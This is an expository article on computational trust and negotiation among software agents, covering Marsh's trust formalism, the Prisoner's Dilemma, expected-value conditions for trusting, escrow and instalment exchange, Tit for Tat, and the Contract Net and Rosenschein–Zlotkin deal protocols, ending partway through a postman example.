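# Trust and negotiation in cooperation between computers and people, and the first models of trust for software agents

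## Software agents, cooperation and trust in basic terms

Research on trust and negotiation between computers and people concerns how programs that act for different people can work together, and with people, when nobody can take anyone else's help for granted. It took shape in the mid-1980s in distributed artificial intelligence (DAI), the field that studies several AI programs working in one environment. Negotiation is an exchange of offers by which parties with partly different interests reach an agreement. Trust affects whether each party expects the others to keep that agreement. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers had written about trust for decades before computer scientists took it up. Stephen Marsh was among the first to turn trust into something a program could calculate, in his University of Stirling doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994),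 which built on his papers of 1992 and 1993.

### Agents and their owners

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, usually on behalf of an owner, who may be a person or an organisation. In *Software agents*, a survey from the laboratories of British Telecommunications, Nwana (1996) reluctantly gave a similar definition. He thought researchers were as unlikely to agree on the meaning of "agent" as on that of "artificial intelligence". The attributes his group looked for are more helpful than the definition. An agent should operate without constant human guidance, interact with other agents and perhaps with people, and learn from experience. He wrote that truly smart agents, by that standard, did not yet exist.

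Nwana traced the idea of software agents to the 1970s and Carl Hewitt's "actors", self-contained software objects that run at the same time and respond to one another's messages. He counted multi-agent systems as a branch of distributed artificial intelligence (DAI), alongside distributed problem solving and parallel AI. Marsh used "DAI" and "multi-agent systems" as names for the same field, and "multi-agent systems" is the name that lasted.

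Questions of trust between programs depend mainly on who built them and for whom. Suppose one laboratory writes a set of programs to monitor a country's air traffic. Each program covers only one region, so they exchange partial results to build a full picture. The laboratory can give every program the same goal and language, and if two of them work against each other, that is a fault to repair.

Nwana and Ndumu (1999), in *A perspective on software agents research*, describe a very different case. A traveller wants to get from a town outside London to a city on the East Coast of the United States, and leaves the arrangements to a program that acts as a personal travel agent. This program has to deal with other programs that represent airlines, railways, hotels and car-hire firms. Different people built these programs separately, and each one serves an owner who wants to make money. All or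 most of the owners may gain from the trip, but no one can set a goal for all the programs.

In this example, the traveller has to trust the travel program with the errand, and the travel program has to judge whether to trust the hotel's program. Early products did poorly at earning users' trust. Nwana quotes a 1993 complaint by the researcher Foner that many commercial "agents" did not inspire enough trust for people to delegate more than trivial tasks to them.

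### The benevolence assumption

Much early work in DAI was closer to the air-traffic case. *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (Durfee, 1992), a short survey of the field, describes the usual arrangement, in which a program with a task it cannot do alone announces the task, collects bids and awards the work to the most suitable bidder. Any program with the skill and the spare time will take the work on, and programs that hold useful results share them without requiring anything in return. This arrangement relies on the benevolence assumption, which is that agents share goals and help one another whenever asked.

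In 1985 the computer scientist Jeffrey Rosenschein and his colleagues began to drop the assumption that agents share goals. Durfee describes the dispute that followed. Critics held that shared goals are contrived because nobody can instil them in autonomous agents, so cooperation has to grow out of self-interest. Defenders replied that the agents are artificial anyway, and that a designer can build common goals into them. They added that even opposing sports teams share the goal of a fair match.

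The reply works for programs from a single laboratory, but it does not apply to the travel case, where the hotel chooses its program's goals and has no reason to let the traveller choose them. Shared goals also do not remove the need to bargain. In Durfee's example, specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing all want to produce a good and profitable car, but they may still disagree about how to do it because each interprets the goal using different knowledge and preferences.

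A theorist can stop assuming that agents are benevolent and share goals but still assume that they are honest, since an agent can pursue its own interests while telling the truth and keeping its promises. Marsh's thesis quotes Rosenschein, who admitted in 1985 that it was "absolutely essential" that "the agents are known to be trustworthy". Rosenschein wrote that the model would need further development to handle shades of untrustworthy behaviour. Marsh started from that gap. He argued that assuming trustworthiness does little harm in a laboratory, because researchers there mostly study and expect cooperative behaviour, but that outside it some parties are unreliable and a few are malicious.

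### Cooperation and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Marsh distinguishes cooperation, collaboration and coordination, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech, using definitions from a 1990 work by Jones. People or agents cooperate when they "work and act together on a task" and share the benefits of doing so. Collaborators work on the task jointly, while cooperators work more independently and exchange information or help where they need it. Coordination means getting parts to function together or in the proper order. When the travel program times a taxi to meet a train, it coordinates the two, whether or not the taxi firm and the railway deal with each other. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road also coordinate, although they share no task.

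Marsh, like most later researchers on trust, focuses on cooperation, particularly cooperation that each party could have declined. If an agent has no choice about helping, its partner doesn't need to wonder whether it will. Outsiders do not always welcome such cooperation, and Marsh takes the examples of monopolies and of robbers who work well together from the sociologist Diego Gambetta.

Game theorists have a standard model of why parties might decline even when cooperation would benefit them all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Imagine two agents that have agreed to swap data, where cooperating means sending the real data and defecting means sending rubbish. With the usual payoffs the game looks like this:

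| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

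Durfee reports two ways DAI researchers found around this result. Rosenschein and his colleagues considered agents that assume everyone else reasons exactly as they do. Such an agent concludes that both players will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, and it cooperates. This assumption is strong, and it is hardest to defend when different owners have built the agents separately. The second way is to repeat the game. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown in the early 1980s that cooperation can emerge among selfish players who meet repeatedly, because a player who defects now may do worse in later rounds.

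The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. Marsh reports a "caution index" that Boyle and Bonacich proposed in 1970. They multiplied what a cooperator loses if the other side defects (1 − 0 = 1) by the temptation to defect (5 − 3 = 2), took the square root, and divided by what each player gains from joint cooperation over joint defection (3 − 1 = 2). For the table above, the index is about 0.71. Raising the reward for joint cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers it to about 0.33, which should make cooperation more likely. Marsh found the measure simplistic. It is easy to compute when an agent knows every payoff but much less useful otherwise.

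### Definitions of trust

Marsh describes a definition of trust published in 1962 by the American psychologist Morton Deutsch as perhaps the most widely accepted. In this definition, a person faces an ambiguous path that can lead to a beneficial or a harmful event. The person perceives that the outcome depends on somebody else's behaviour and that the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit. The person makes a trusting choice by taking the path and a distrustful choice by declining it.

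The travel program can face such a path when an unfamiliar hotel offers a room for 80 pounds, payable in advance, and the same room costs 100 pounds elsewhere. The traveller saves 20 pounds if the hotel honours the booking, but otherwise loses the 80 pounds and still needs a room.

Deutsch's definition depends on what the person perceives, so two parties can disagree about whether accepting the same offer requires trust. It also doesn't specify the motive for the choice. In a 1973 book, Deutsch listed nine reasons for making a trusting choice and illustrated them with the story of a suitor who must open one of two doors. Behind one is a lady and behind the other a tiger, and a princess who loves him points to one of them. He might follow her signal out of despair, because he will be executed if he stays put, out of fear of looking like a coward, or because he is a gambler. Deutsch concentrated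 on the case in which the suitor expects to find what he desires rather than what he fears. Marsh does too, although he also allows for despair to some extent.

The requirement that the harm exceed the benefit has drawn objections. Golembiewski and McConkie, reviewing the subject in 1975, wrote only that people "sometimes" see the loss as greater. For them, trust implies uncertainty and some optimism about the outcome. Marsh agrees and lets his agents trust when little is at stake. He also cites in support the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's remark that trust is required only if a bad outcome would make one regret the action. This reading is doubtful, because just before that remark, in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) cites Deutsch with approval and says trust is possible only where the damage may exceed the advantage. Otherwise, in his view, the choice is a matter of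 ordinary calculation.

Luhmann's essay first appeared in *Trust*, a collection edited by Gambetta (1988). Gambetta's own chapter, "Can We Trust Trust?", gave the definition that computer scientists could use most directly. As Marsh quotes it, trust is "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform a particular action. The truster forms this estimate before being able to monitor the action, or without ever being able to, and the action has to affect what the truster does. The travel program's trust in the hotel is therefore a number between 0 and 1, set before the guest arrives. The definition does not cover an opinion about another hotel that has no bearing on tonight's booking.

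A program can store, compare and revise a number, and Marsh built his formulas on values of this general kind. Gambetta also wrote that people act on trust above a certain threshold, and that this threshold differs between people and, for the same person, between circumstances. Reducing trust to one probability leaves out the reasons for it. A hotel that means to cheat and one that is merely badly run may get the same number, and later researchers responded by treating trust as a set of beliefs. Deutsch and Gambetta both describe trust as an expectation, held under risk, that the other party (the trustee) will do what the truster depends on.

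### Confidence and reliance

In the essay, Luhmann mainly aims to separate trust from confidence. Both are expectations that may be disappointed. His example of confidence is leaving the house each morning without a weapon. Most people do this without considering an alternative, and if someone attacks them, they blame the attacker or the state of the city. A person who considered carrying a weapon but chose not to would be trusting, and might regret the choice after an attack.

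The same act can therefore involve either confidence or trust, regardless of how likely it is to go wrong. Luhmann adds that confidence can turn into trust once people see that they could avoid the relation. In these terms, an employee whose firm books all travel through one program either has confidence in it or lacks it, while a customer who picks that program from several trusts it. Deutsch used the word "confidence" differently. He called his central case "trust as confidence", meaning a hopeful expectation under risk, which Luhmann would call trust.

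The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* starts from the things people cannot always guard themselves, such as a rubber tree that a travelling owner has to leave in someone's care. If an automatic watering device fails and the plant dies, the owner is disappointed. If a neighbour promised to water the plant and did not bother, the owner can also feel let down, because the arrangement depended on the neighbour's good will. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) repeats her first approximation to a definition of trust: "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will.

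Baier and Luhmann disagree about whether trust requires a choice. Luhmann holds that a person who never considers the alternatives is not trusting. Baier denies that trust has to begin with a voluntary act or that the truster must think of betrayal. Her account fits much of ordinary life, where people discover that they trusted someone only when it goes wrong. Luhmann's account fits a program better, because a program that calculates whether to accept an offer always compares accepting with refusing.

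Baier's distinction also raises a difficulty for the idea of trust between people and machines. It is far from clear that a hotel's booking program has good will or ill will towards anybody. If it has neither, then on her account the traveller can only rely on the program, and any trust goes to the people behind it. Marsh argued instead that trust applies to inanimate things as well. The definitions of Deutsch and Gambetta suit his purpose because they depend on what the truster expects, and Gambetta's does not require the trustee to be a person.

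### When trusting pays

An expectation does not yet settle what to do. The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated situations of trust as a subclass of situations of risk, those in which the risk depends on how another actor performs. He gave a condition for accepting it. Let p be the probability that the trustee comes through. Trusting pays when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss.

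In the hotel case, the gain is 20 pounds and the loss is 80. Trusting the hotel is worthwhile on average when 20p is greater than 80(1 − p), so p must exceed 0.8. At 0.8, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 16 pounds. If the travel program estimates the hotel's reliability at 0.9, accepting the offer gains 10 pounds on average. At 0.7, accepting it loses 10 pounds on average.

Rearranged, the condition is that p must exceed the loss divided by the sum of gain and loss. Deutsch's disputed last requirement, that the loss exceed the gain, therefore puts the threshold above one half, so anyone who trusts on these terms must think the trustee more likely than not to come through. If the figures are reversed, with 80 to gain and 20 to lose, the threshold falls to 0.2, and it would be worth dealing with a hotel that one expects to cheat two times in three. Most people would call that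 a gamble, which Deutsch listed separately, so he had a reason for keeping his requirement. But his definition also excludes small everyday favours in which there is little to lose and nobody is gambling.

Coleman's condition assumes a truster who cares only about the average outcome. Deutsch had proposed a similar inequality that adds a "security level", which differs from person to person, to the side of the loss. For a cautious traveller with a security level of 10, p has to exceed 0.9 before the same room is worth booking. Coleman's condition also assumes that refusing brings no loss, which is not true in the case Deutsch called trust as despair. Suppose every other hotel is full and a night without a room would be as bad as losing 30 pounds. An honoured booking is now 50 pounds better than refusing, because the traveller saves 20 pounds and avoids the loss of 30. A broken booking is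 still 80 pounds worse than refusing, since the traveller has no room either way. The threshold falls to 80 divided by 130, or about 0.62, and the traveller may sensibly book with a hotel that looked too risky before.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, no probability p that the other agent will cooperate is high enough to make cooperating the better choice. An agent gets 3p on average by cooperating and 4p + 1 by defecting. Defecting always yields more, and its advantage grows as the agent becomes surer that its partner will cooperate. Expecting the other party to cooperate is therefore not enough to produce cooperation when the truster can also exploit that party.

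Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile even when trust is low. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that the partner either always defects or cooperates until the agent defects, then always defects. With the second kind of partner, steady cooperation earns 30 points on average and immediate defection earns 14, a gain of 16 from cooperating. With a partner that always defects, an agent that cooperates in the first round and defects afterwards loses 1 point compared with defecting throughout. By Coleman's condition, a gain of 16 and a loss of 1 mean that an agent should cooperate if it sees at least a 6 per cent chance that its partner is the cooperative kind. If the chance of another round is only 60 per cent, the gain shrinks to 1 and the chance of a cooperative partner has to exceed one half. If the chance of another round is 50 per cent or below,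 cooperation never earns more than defection, however much the agent trusts its partner.

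## The argument that cooperation needs negotiation and trust

Repeated play can make cooperation pay even for agents that hardly trust each other, so it is not obvious that agents need trust at all. Researchers in DAI nevertheless came to argue that programs with different owners need both negotiation and trust. No single author set out the whole argument, but taken together their work contains five premises:

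1. Agents with different owners have partly conflicting goals and private information.
2. No designer can therefore fix a joint plan for them, so they have to agree on one.
3. They carry out the agreement later, and partly out of one another's sight.
4. Checking and enforcing the agreement is costly and never covers everything.
5. Each party therefore has to judge whether the other will perform.

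Rosenschein and his colleagues argued from 1985 that agents may have conflicting goals. Durfee added in 1992 that agents with shared goals still need to negotiate, but he did not treat trust as a topic of its own. The points about delay and enforcement came from social scientists, particularly Gambetta and the economist Partha Dasgupta, and Marsh drew the conclusion about trust for software agents. In *Trust in distributed artificial intelligence*, a 1992 workshop paper, he argued that trust allows agents to interact where no effective interaction was possible before. An agent that knowingly accepts a risk can also prepare for bad behaviour and limit the damage.

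### Conflicting goals and private information

Suppose a traveller would pay up to 100 pounds for a room that costs the hotel 50 pounds to provide. Any price in between leaves both better off, but they disagree about which price to choose. If each side's program reported its owner's limit truthfully, a fixed rule could set the price halfway, at 75 pounds. One could therefore object that private information is only an engineering problem, since programs can exchange such figures instantly.

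But each side can gain by misreporting. If the travel program gives its limit as 80, the rule sets the price at 65 and the traveller saves 10 pounds. The hotel's program has the same reason to overstate its costs. If it claims that the room costs 85 while the travel program claims a limit of 80, no price is acceptable to both, and the two sides lose a deal worth 50 pounds between them. Durfee noted that agents might choose to lie to each other, and cited work by Gilad Zlotkin and Rosenschein on deception in negotiation. Designers of bargaining protocols have since looked for rules under which agents gain nothing by lying.

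### Cooperation without negotiation

Some of the same researchers also showed how much agents can achieve when they cannot communicate. In *Cooperation without communication*, first presented in 1986, Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1988) asked how far rationality alone constrains what such agents do. One simple constraint is that a rational agent never chooses an action if another would leave it better off no matter what the other agents do.

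Two delivery programs might each have to send a lorry to one of a depot's two gates. Suppose the first lorry is so close to the north gate that going there is always its best choice. If the second program has this information, it can send its lorry to the south gate and avoid a queue without either program sending a message. But it needs the first program's costs, which a different owner may keep private. The reasoning also fails when both lorries are equally far from both gates. The best gate for each then depends on which one the other uses, and there are two equally good ways to send them to different gates.

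A convention can settle such cases. Durfee uses the term for rules of interaction that need no communication, such as driving on a particular side of the road. Where no convention exists, agents can look for a choice that stands out. In his example, people who become separated from each other head for the car or the lobby because each believes the others will think of the same place.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea further in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agents Societies* (1992). In their model, a designer forbids certain actions in certain situations before the agents start to run. The law is useful if each agent can still reach its goals while everyone obeys it. For example, warehouse robots could follow one-way lanes and never have to negotiate at a crossing. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding a useful law is in general NP-complete,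 so no known method stays fast on all cases as they grow. They also identified conditions under which the problem is easier.

Conventions and social laws remove the need to negotiate many routine encounters. They work best where nobody gains by breaking them. A driver who switches to the wrong side of the road endangers himself as well as others, but a hotel that takes payment and gives the room to somebody else may profit. A social law also needs a lawmaker with authority over every program, and in a travel market the programs' owners would first have to agree on a lawmaker. Even with a convention in place, the traveller would still prefer to pay 55 and the hotel would still prefer to charge 95. The second premise therefore holds for terms on which the parties' interests conflict, but not for coordination in general.

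Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, extended the work on agents that cannot communicate to cover agents that exchange messages and promises. They showed that communication can help resolve conflicts. But a promise helps only if the other party has some reason to believe it.

### Delay, checking and enforcement

Some exchanges involve no delay. Two programs that trade files through a shared server can have the server release both files at once, so neither has to rely on the other to deliver later. This works for goods the server can hold and inspect, but not for something like a hotel room booked for next month.

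Two parties can reach an agreement without being certain that they have. Durfee cites a 1984 paper by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses on what agents can know about each other when messages may be lost. Suppose the travel program accepts the hotel's offer. The program does not know whether its acceptance arrived until the hotel confirms it, and the hotel does not know whether its confirmation arrived until the program acknowledges it. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no finite number of messages gives the two common knowledge that they have agreed. Real programs stop after a few messages and accept the remaining risk. Durfee describes research on coordination in which agents do this deliberately, on the grounds that beyond some point complete agreement takes more effort than it is worth.

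Penalties and escrow can reduce the remaining risk but may not remove it. Suppose the hotel takes 80 pounds in advance and would save 50 pounds by not providing the room. A fine deters the hotel if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds 50 pounds. The fine must exceed 100 pounds if the hotel would have to pay half the time, and 500 pounds if it would have to pay one time in ten. Somebody also has to pursue the claim. A traveller who has lost 80 pounds will not spend 90 pounds to recover it, and a hotel that knows this can ignore the fine.

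Marsh made a similar point about the law. Some matters are too small for a legal contract, and demanding one from a friend can cause mistrust. He concluded that agents still need to consider trust, if only to decide when to resort to the law.

With escrow, a third party holds the traveller's 80 pounds until the hotel provides the room, so the hotel gains nothing by taking the booking and then not providing it. But the third party charges a fee and has to find out whether the room was as promised. A dishonest traveller may claim that it was not.

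In *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (1995), Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied a method of exchange that needs no third party. The two sides divide the exchange into instalments small enough that neither gains by stopping. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 80 pounds for data worth 100 pounds to the buyer, which cost the seller 60 pounds to supply. Each side gains 20 pounds if the exchange goes through. But if the buyer pays everything first, the seller can keep the money and save 60 pounds by delivering nothing.

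Suppose the exchange is divided into ten equal instalments. The buyer pays 8 pounds before each one, and the seller then spends 6 pounds to deliver data worth 10 pounds. After the last payment, the seller has no further profit to expect and saves 6 pounds by not delivering. A buyer who foresees this will not make the last payment. The ninth instalment then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier payment, back to the first. Small instalments are therefore not enough on their own to sustain the exchange.

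The seller must also lose something by breaking off, such as business with other customers. If that loss is 7 pounds, the seller will spend 6 pounds on the last delivery to avoid it. The seller will make the earlier deliveries too, because stopping sooner would also forfeit the profit on the rest. With only five equal instalments, each delivery costs 12 pounds, so the last one is not worth making and the exchange collapses again.

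Instalments that shrink over time work better. Suppose the five deliveries cost the seller 20, 15, 11, 8 and 6 pounds, with payments in proportion. After the first payment, the seller can spend 20 pounds on delivery or stop. Stopping loses 7 pounds of other business and 13.33 pounds of profit on the remaining four instalments, or 20.33 in all, so delivering is better. The same holds at every later step. Equal instalments would need at least nine steps to do the same.

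This method greatly reduces how much the buyer has to trust the seller. If the buyer pays everything at once, the probability that the seller will complete the exchange has to exceed 0.8, as in the hotel case. With ten equal instalments, the buyer risks 8 pounds on the first payment for the same eventual gain. If the seller will either complete the exchange or cheat immediately, the probability of completion only has to exceed 8/28, or about 0.29.

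But the method only suits goods that the parties can divide and check as they go. It would not work for a flight, because half a flight is useless to a traveller. The seller must also lose something by breaking off the exchange. In an open system, where agents may come and go, a cheat can escape that loss. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, describe a seller that supplies poor goods, leaves as soon as it has the money, and returns under a new identity.

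### Repeated dealings in place of trust

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod argued that cooperation rests on how long a relationship is likely to last, not on trust. His best-known evidence came from computer tournaments. He invited game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played each other in matches of 200 rounds.

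The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with Tit for Tat, the simplest entry. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged about 504 points per match, where unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 600 and mutual defection 200. Axelrod then published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Each match now had a small chance of ending after every round, so no program could plan to defect in a known last round. Tit for Tat won again. It can never outscore its partner in a match, but it did well overall because it led many partners to cooperate.

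Tit for Tat's success depends on the chance w of another round. An agent that always cooperates with Tit for Tat earns 3 points a round. If it alternates between defecting and cooperating, it earns 5 and 0 by turns. Each 5 comes before the matching 0 and is therefore more likely to be received, so the average, weighted by the chance of reaching each round, is 5/(1 + w). This is less than 3 only when w exceeds two thirds. Against the unforgiving partner described earlier, w needs only to exceed one half, because the agent can exploit that partner only once.

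Axelrod also discussed soldiers in the trenches of the First World War. In quiet sectors, opposing units that faced each other for long periods often avoided doing serious harm. A side that shot to kill could expect the other to do the same the next day.

This is good evidence that cooperation does not require goodwill. It is less clear whether cooperation also works without any expectation that the partner will reciprocate. Gambetta observed that Tit for Tat has to begin as if it trusted its partner. Ramchurn and colleagues go further and write that agents that adopt it do trust each other. That seems too strong, because the program contains no estimate of what its partner will do. The expectation more likely belongs to the program's owner. An owner who chooses Tit for Tat over a program that always defects must think that enough of the program's future partners will reciprocate.

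The prospect of further rounds makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players expect defection, defecting in every round is also a stable outcome. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) draws on experiments with repeated games to argue that a cooperative equilibrium is not enough, because cooperation depends strongly on what players believe about their opponent's strategy.

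Tit for Tat also relies on seeing correctly what the partner did, which is often impossible according to the third premise. Suppose two agents play Tit for Tat and one mistakes a cooperative move for a defection. It defects in the next round, its partner copies that defection in the round after, and the two keep taking turns exploiting each other. They now average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If such mistakes occur from time to time, the long-run average falls to about 2.25. Tit for Tat has no way to break this pattern, but an agent could do so if it could estimate whether a bad result was deliberate.

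### Calculated trust and risk

Another objection is that the argument's final step has nothing to do with trust. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that people who calculate whether to rely on someone in business are simply taking a risk. He used Coleman's own cases, including one in which a Norwegian shipowner needs money at once to get a ship out of an Amsterdam repair yard, and a London merchant banker arranges it after a telephone call. Coleman treats this as trust, but Williamson thought the banker had judged that the expected gain was worth the risk, and that the word "trust" adds nothing to the explanation. He wanted to keep the word for close personal relations, in which people do not calculate in this way.

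If Williamson is right about the word "trust", the numbers that DAI researchers give their agents are estimates of risk. The travel program still has to decide whether a probability of 0.7 or 0.9 is closer to the truth before it can apply Coleman's condition. His objection is more useful as a warning against inferring too much from the name. A program with a high "trust value" for a hotel has no personal relationship with it, and the number is not evidence that the hotel will keep its agreements once cheating becomes profitable.

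The sociologist Karen Cook and the political scientists Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi also defined trust narrowly in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005). For them, one person trusts another when he believes the other has an interest in taking his interests seriously, usually because the other values their relationship. A person can have only a limited number of such relationships. They argued that most cooperation in a large society depends instead on laws, professional bodies, incentives within organisations and social norms. For example, a patient can accept treatment from a surgeon he doesn't know because a hospital employs the surgeon and a professional body can punish misconduct.

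On Gambetta's broader definition, the patient does trust the surgeon, since the patient expects good treatment and cannot monitor it. This part of the disagreement is about words, but the two views also differ on what a designer should build. Each agent needs a memory of its partners if agents rely on each other because they remember past dealings. If they rely on licences and sanctions instead, the designer might do better to work on those.

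### Trust in agents and trust in rules

Ramchurn and colleagues divide the field similarly. Individual-level trust is one agent's beliefs about whether another is honest or will return favours. System-level trust comes from the rules of interaction, which are meant to force agents to be trustworthy. They found that much of the research had dealt with the two separately.

They illustrate the second kind with auctions. In an English auction, the bidders call out their bids, so the auctioneer cannot tamper with them. But the auctioneer cannot rely on learning what the goods are worth to the winner, who only has to bid slightly more than anybody else. A sealed second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, solves this problem. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the goods at 100 pounds can safely bid 100, because the bid affects whether the bidder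 wins but not the price.

The sealed auction, however, creates a new need for trust. If the next-highest bid is 70 pounds, a dishonest auctioneer can claim it was 99 pounds and collect 29 pounds more. The rules give bidders a reason to be honest only if they trust the auctioneer to follow the rules.

Dasgupta had described the same problem for enforcement in general. According to Marsh, he argued that people have no incentive to be trustworthy if nobody punishes them for breaking trust, and since everyone knows this, nobody will deal with them. The threat of punishment has to be credible, so the agency that punishes must itself be trustworthy. People will also lose trust in the agency if they have no way to punish it, such as voting a government out of office.

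Enforcement is still useful, because an enforcer is often easier to judge than a stranger. Thousands of customers may use the same escrow firm, compare their experiences and share the cost of an audit. But the risk is then concentrated in that firm. Suppose it handles 1,000 bookings a month, holds 80 pounds for each for a month, and charges a fee of 1 pound per booking. It then holds 80,000 pounds of other people's money and earns 1,000 pounds a month. Stealing the deposits would bring in as much as 80 months of fees, so the prospect of future business may not be enough to keep the firm honest. A regulator could supervise it, but people would then have to trust the regulator.

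Marsh considered an enforcer for societies of software agents. He adapted the idea from the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky, whose systems strictly enforce explicit rules about the messages that programs may exchange. Marsh thought strict enforcement was impossible in a large society of distributed agents. His enforcer would help agents draw up contracts and would punish those that broke them, for instance by fining an agent's owner or excluding the agent for a time. It would be a backstop if things went wrong, and agents would still have to choose their partners carefully.

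Ramchurn and colleagues also note that rules that force agents to vote truthfully may make the result too hard to compute. They conclude that the two levels of trust complement each other. Agents have to judge one another where rules cannot ensure good conduct without a loss of efficiency, and rules can limit what may go wrong where agents know too little to judge. System-level trust thus reduces the parties' need to trust each other, but requires them to place some trust in whoever runs the system.

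### Whether trust is necessary, helpful or replaceable

The argument's conclusion can mean that cooperation is impossible without trust, that trust makes cooperation easier, or that trust is one of several ways to secure it. Marsh often makes the strongest claim, calling trust a necessary part of cooperation, but he applies the word very widely. He sees a primitive form of trust among vampire bats, because those that have fed well share blood with hungry ones, which later return the favour. He also sees a limited form in a telephone network whose nodes route calls through one another. If every case of reliance counts as trust, cooperation without trust is impossible by definition, and a designer cannot use the claim to decide what to put into an agent.

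The claim that cooperation needs trust is false if trust means an expectation that an agent forms and can revise. Tit for Tat cooperates without any such expectation, and so do robots that follow one-way lanes. A weaker claim by the philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Marsh quotes, still holds. Williams wrote that cooperation requires trust in the sense that dependent parties need "some degree of assurance" that the others will not defect. This assurance may come from a partner's record, its wish for future business, an escrow firm or a court. Trust in the partner can therefore be replaced, although each substitute works only under certain conditions.

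The claim that trust helps cooperation is hard to test. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) objects that much earlier work in economics and multi-agent systems treated trust as simply a high level of cooperation. A study that does this confuses an outcome with one of its causes, so it cannot show whether trust contributed to the result. The paper instead defines trust as reduced monitoring, so the less an agent checks on a partner, the more it trusts that partner.

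The hotel case shows why reduced monitoring can be valuable. The traveller stands to gain 20 pounds or lose 80. Suppose that for 5 pounds the travel program can find out for certain whether the hotel will honour the booking. If p is the probability that it will, checking first is worth 20p − 5 pounds on average. Booking without a check is better when the expected loss, 80(1 − p), is less than 5 pounds, so p must exceed about 0.94. Walking away without a check is better when p is below 0.25. Between these values, checking is best. A program with no estimate of p cannot tell which case applies, so it will pay for unnecessary checks or skip useful ones.

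Some recent evidence suggests that excessive checking can harm a team's performance. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents built on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. It measured trust by how far an agent's checking of a partner falls as the partner builds up a good record. To separate trust from general caution, the researchers compared each model with a version of itself that carried no memory from one game to the next. Judged by the coins its team collected, the model that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions won every scenario that involved adversity. The model that never formed trust lost all of them. A penalty for indecision caused 99 per cent of its deaths in the game, and misplaced trust caused very few. The researchers conclude that requiring as much checking as possible is not a safety policy. However, the size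 of the effect depends on the penalty built into the game, and the winning model was decisive as well as trusting, so the comparison does not show how much trust alone contributed.

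## How software agents negotiate

DAI researchers wrote rules for negotiation between programs several years before they questioned the benevolence assumption. The programs in the early systems shared a goal and negotiated over which of them should do each job. Rosenschein and his colleagues then asked what rules would suit agents with different goals.

### The Contract Net

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) set out the best-known negotiation rules for programs that share a goal. He wrote them for a distributed problem solver, a set of computers or "nodes" that work on parts of one problem, and demonstrated them on a distributed sensing problem.

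The rules follow the pattern of announcement, bid and award described earlier. In a network that tracks vehicles across a region, a node that needs help watching the north-east corner acts as the manager, and the best bidder becomes its contractor. A contractor may in turn divide its task and announce the parts, so a node can be the contractor for one task and the manager of another.

Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, describe loosely connected programs that cooperate to solve a problem. In a bid, a program reports its ability to do a task. The manager can believe the report because a program gains nothing by winning work that another program would do better.

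That stops being true when the nodes have different owners. If the manager pays for the work, a bidder may exaggerate its abilities to win the contract. Another may ignore a low-paying task that it could do better than any other node.

### Deals between agents with different goals

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth gave each agent its own payoff for every combination of actions and let the agents propose joint plans before acting. An agent accepts a plan if it expects a higher payoff than it would get without a deal. Two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore agree to cooperate, which gives them 3 each instead of 1. The deal has to be binding, because an agent that could still defect after agreeing would do so to get 5 instead of 3.

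Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin built a theory of protocol design on this idea, which they presented in 1993 and in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They assumed that companies building agents can agree on a protocol, or set of public rules, but that each company privately decides its own agent's strategy. In chess, the protocol would be the rules that define the legal moves, and a strategy would be a way of choosing among them.

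Their main results concern "task-oriented domains", where each agent starts with a list of jobs, no job interferes with another, and the agents may save effort by redistributing the jobs. In the standard example, two postmen start at the post office, each with a sack of letters to deliver before returning. Only distance matters, because a postman can carry any number of letters.

Suppose two postmen each have letters for a farm 2 miles west of the post office and for a church 1 mile east. Each would walk 6 miles alone. A deal is any division of the work that gets every letter delivered. A postman's gain is the distance he would walk alone minus the distance he walks under the deal. If they fail to agree, each delivers his own letters and gains nothing.

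Acceptable deals meet two conditions. Neither postman walks further than he would alone, and no other deal would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Four divisions qualify here:

| A delivers to | B delivers to | A's gain | B's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| church | farm | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| farm | church | 2 | 4 | 8 |
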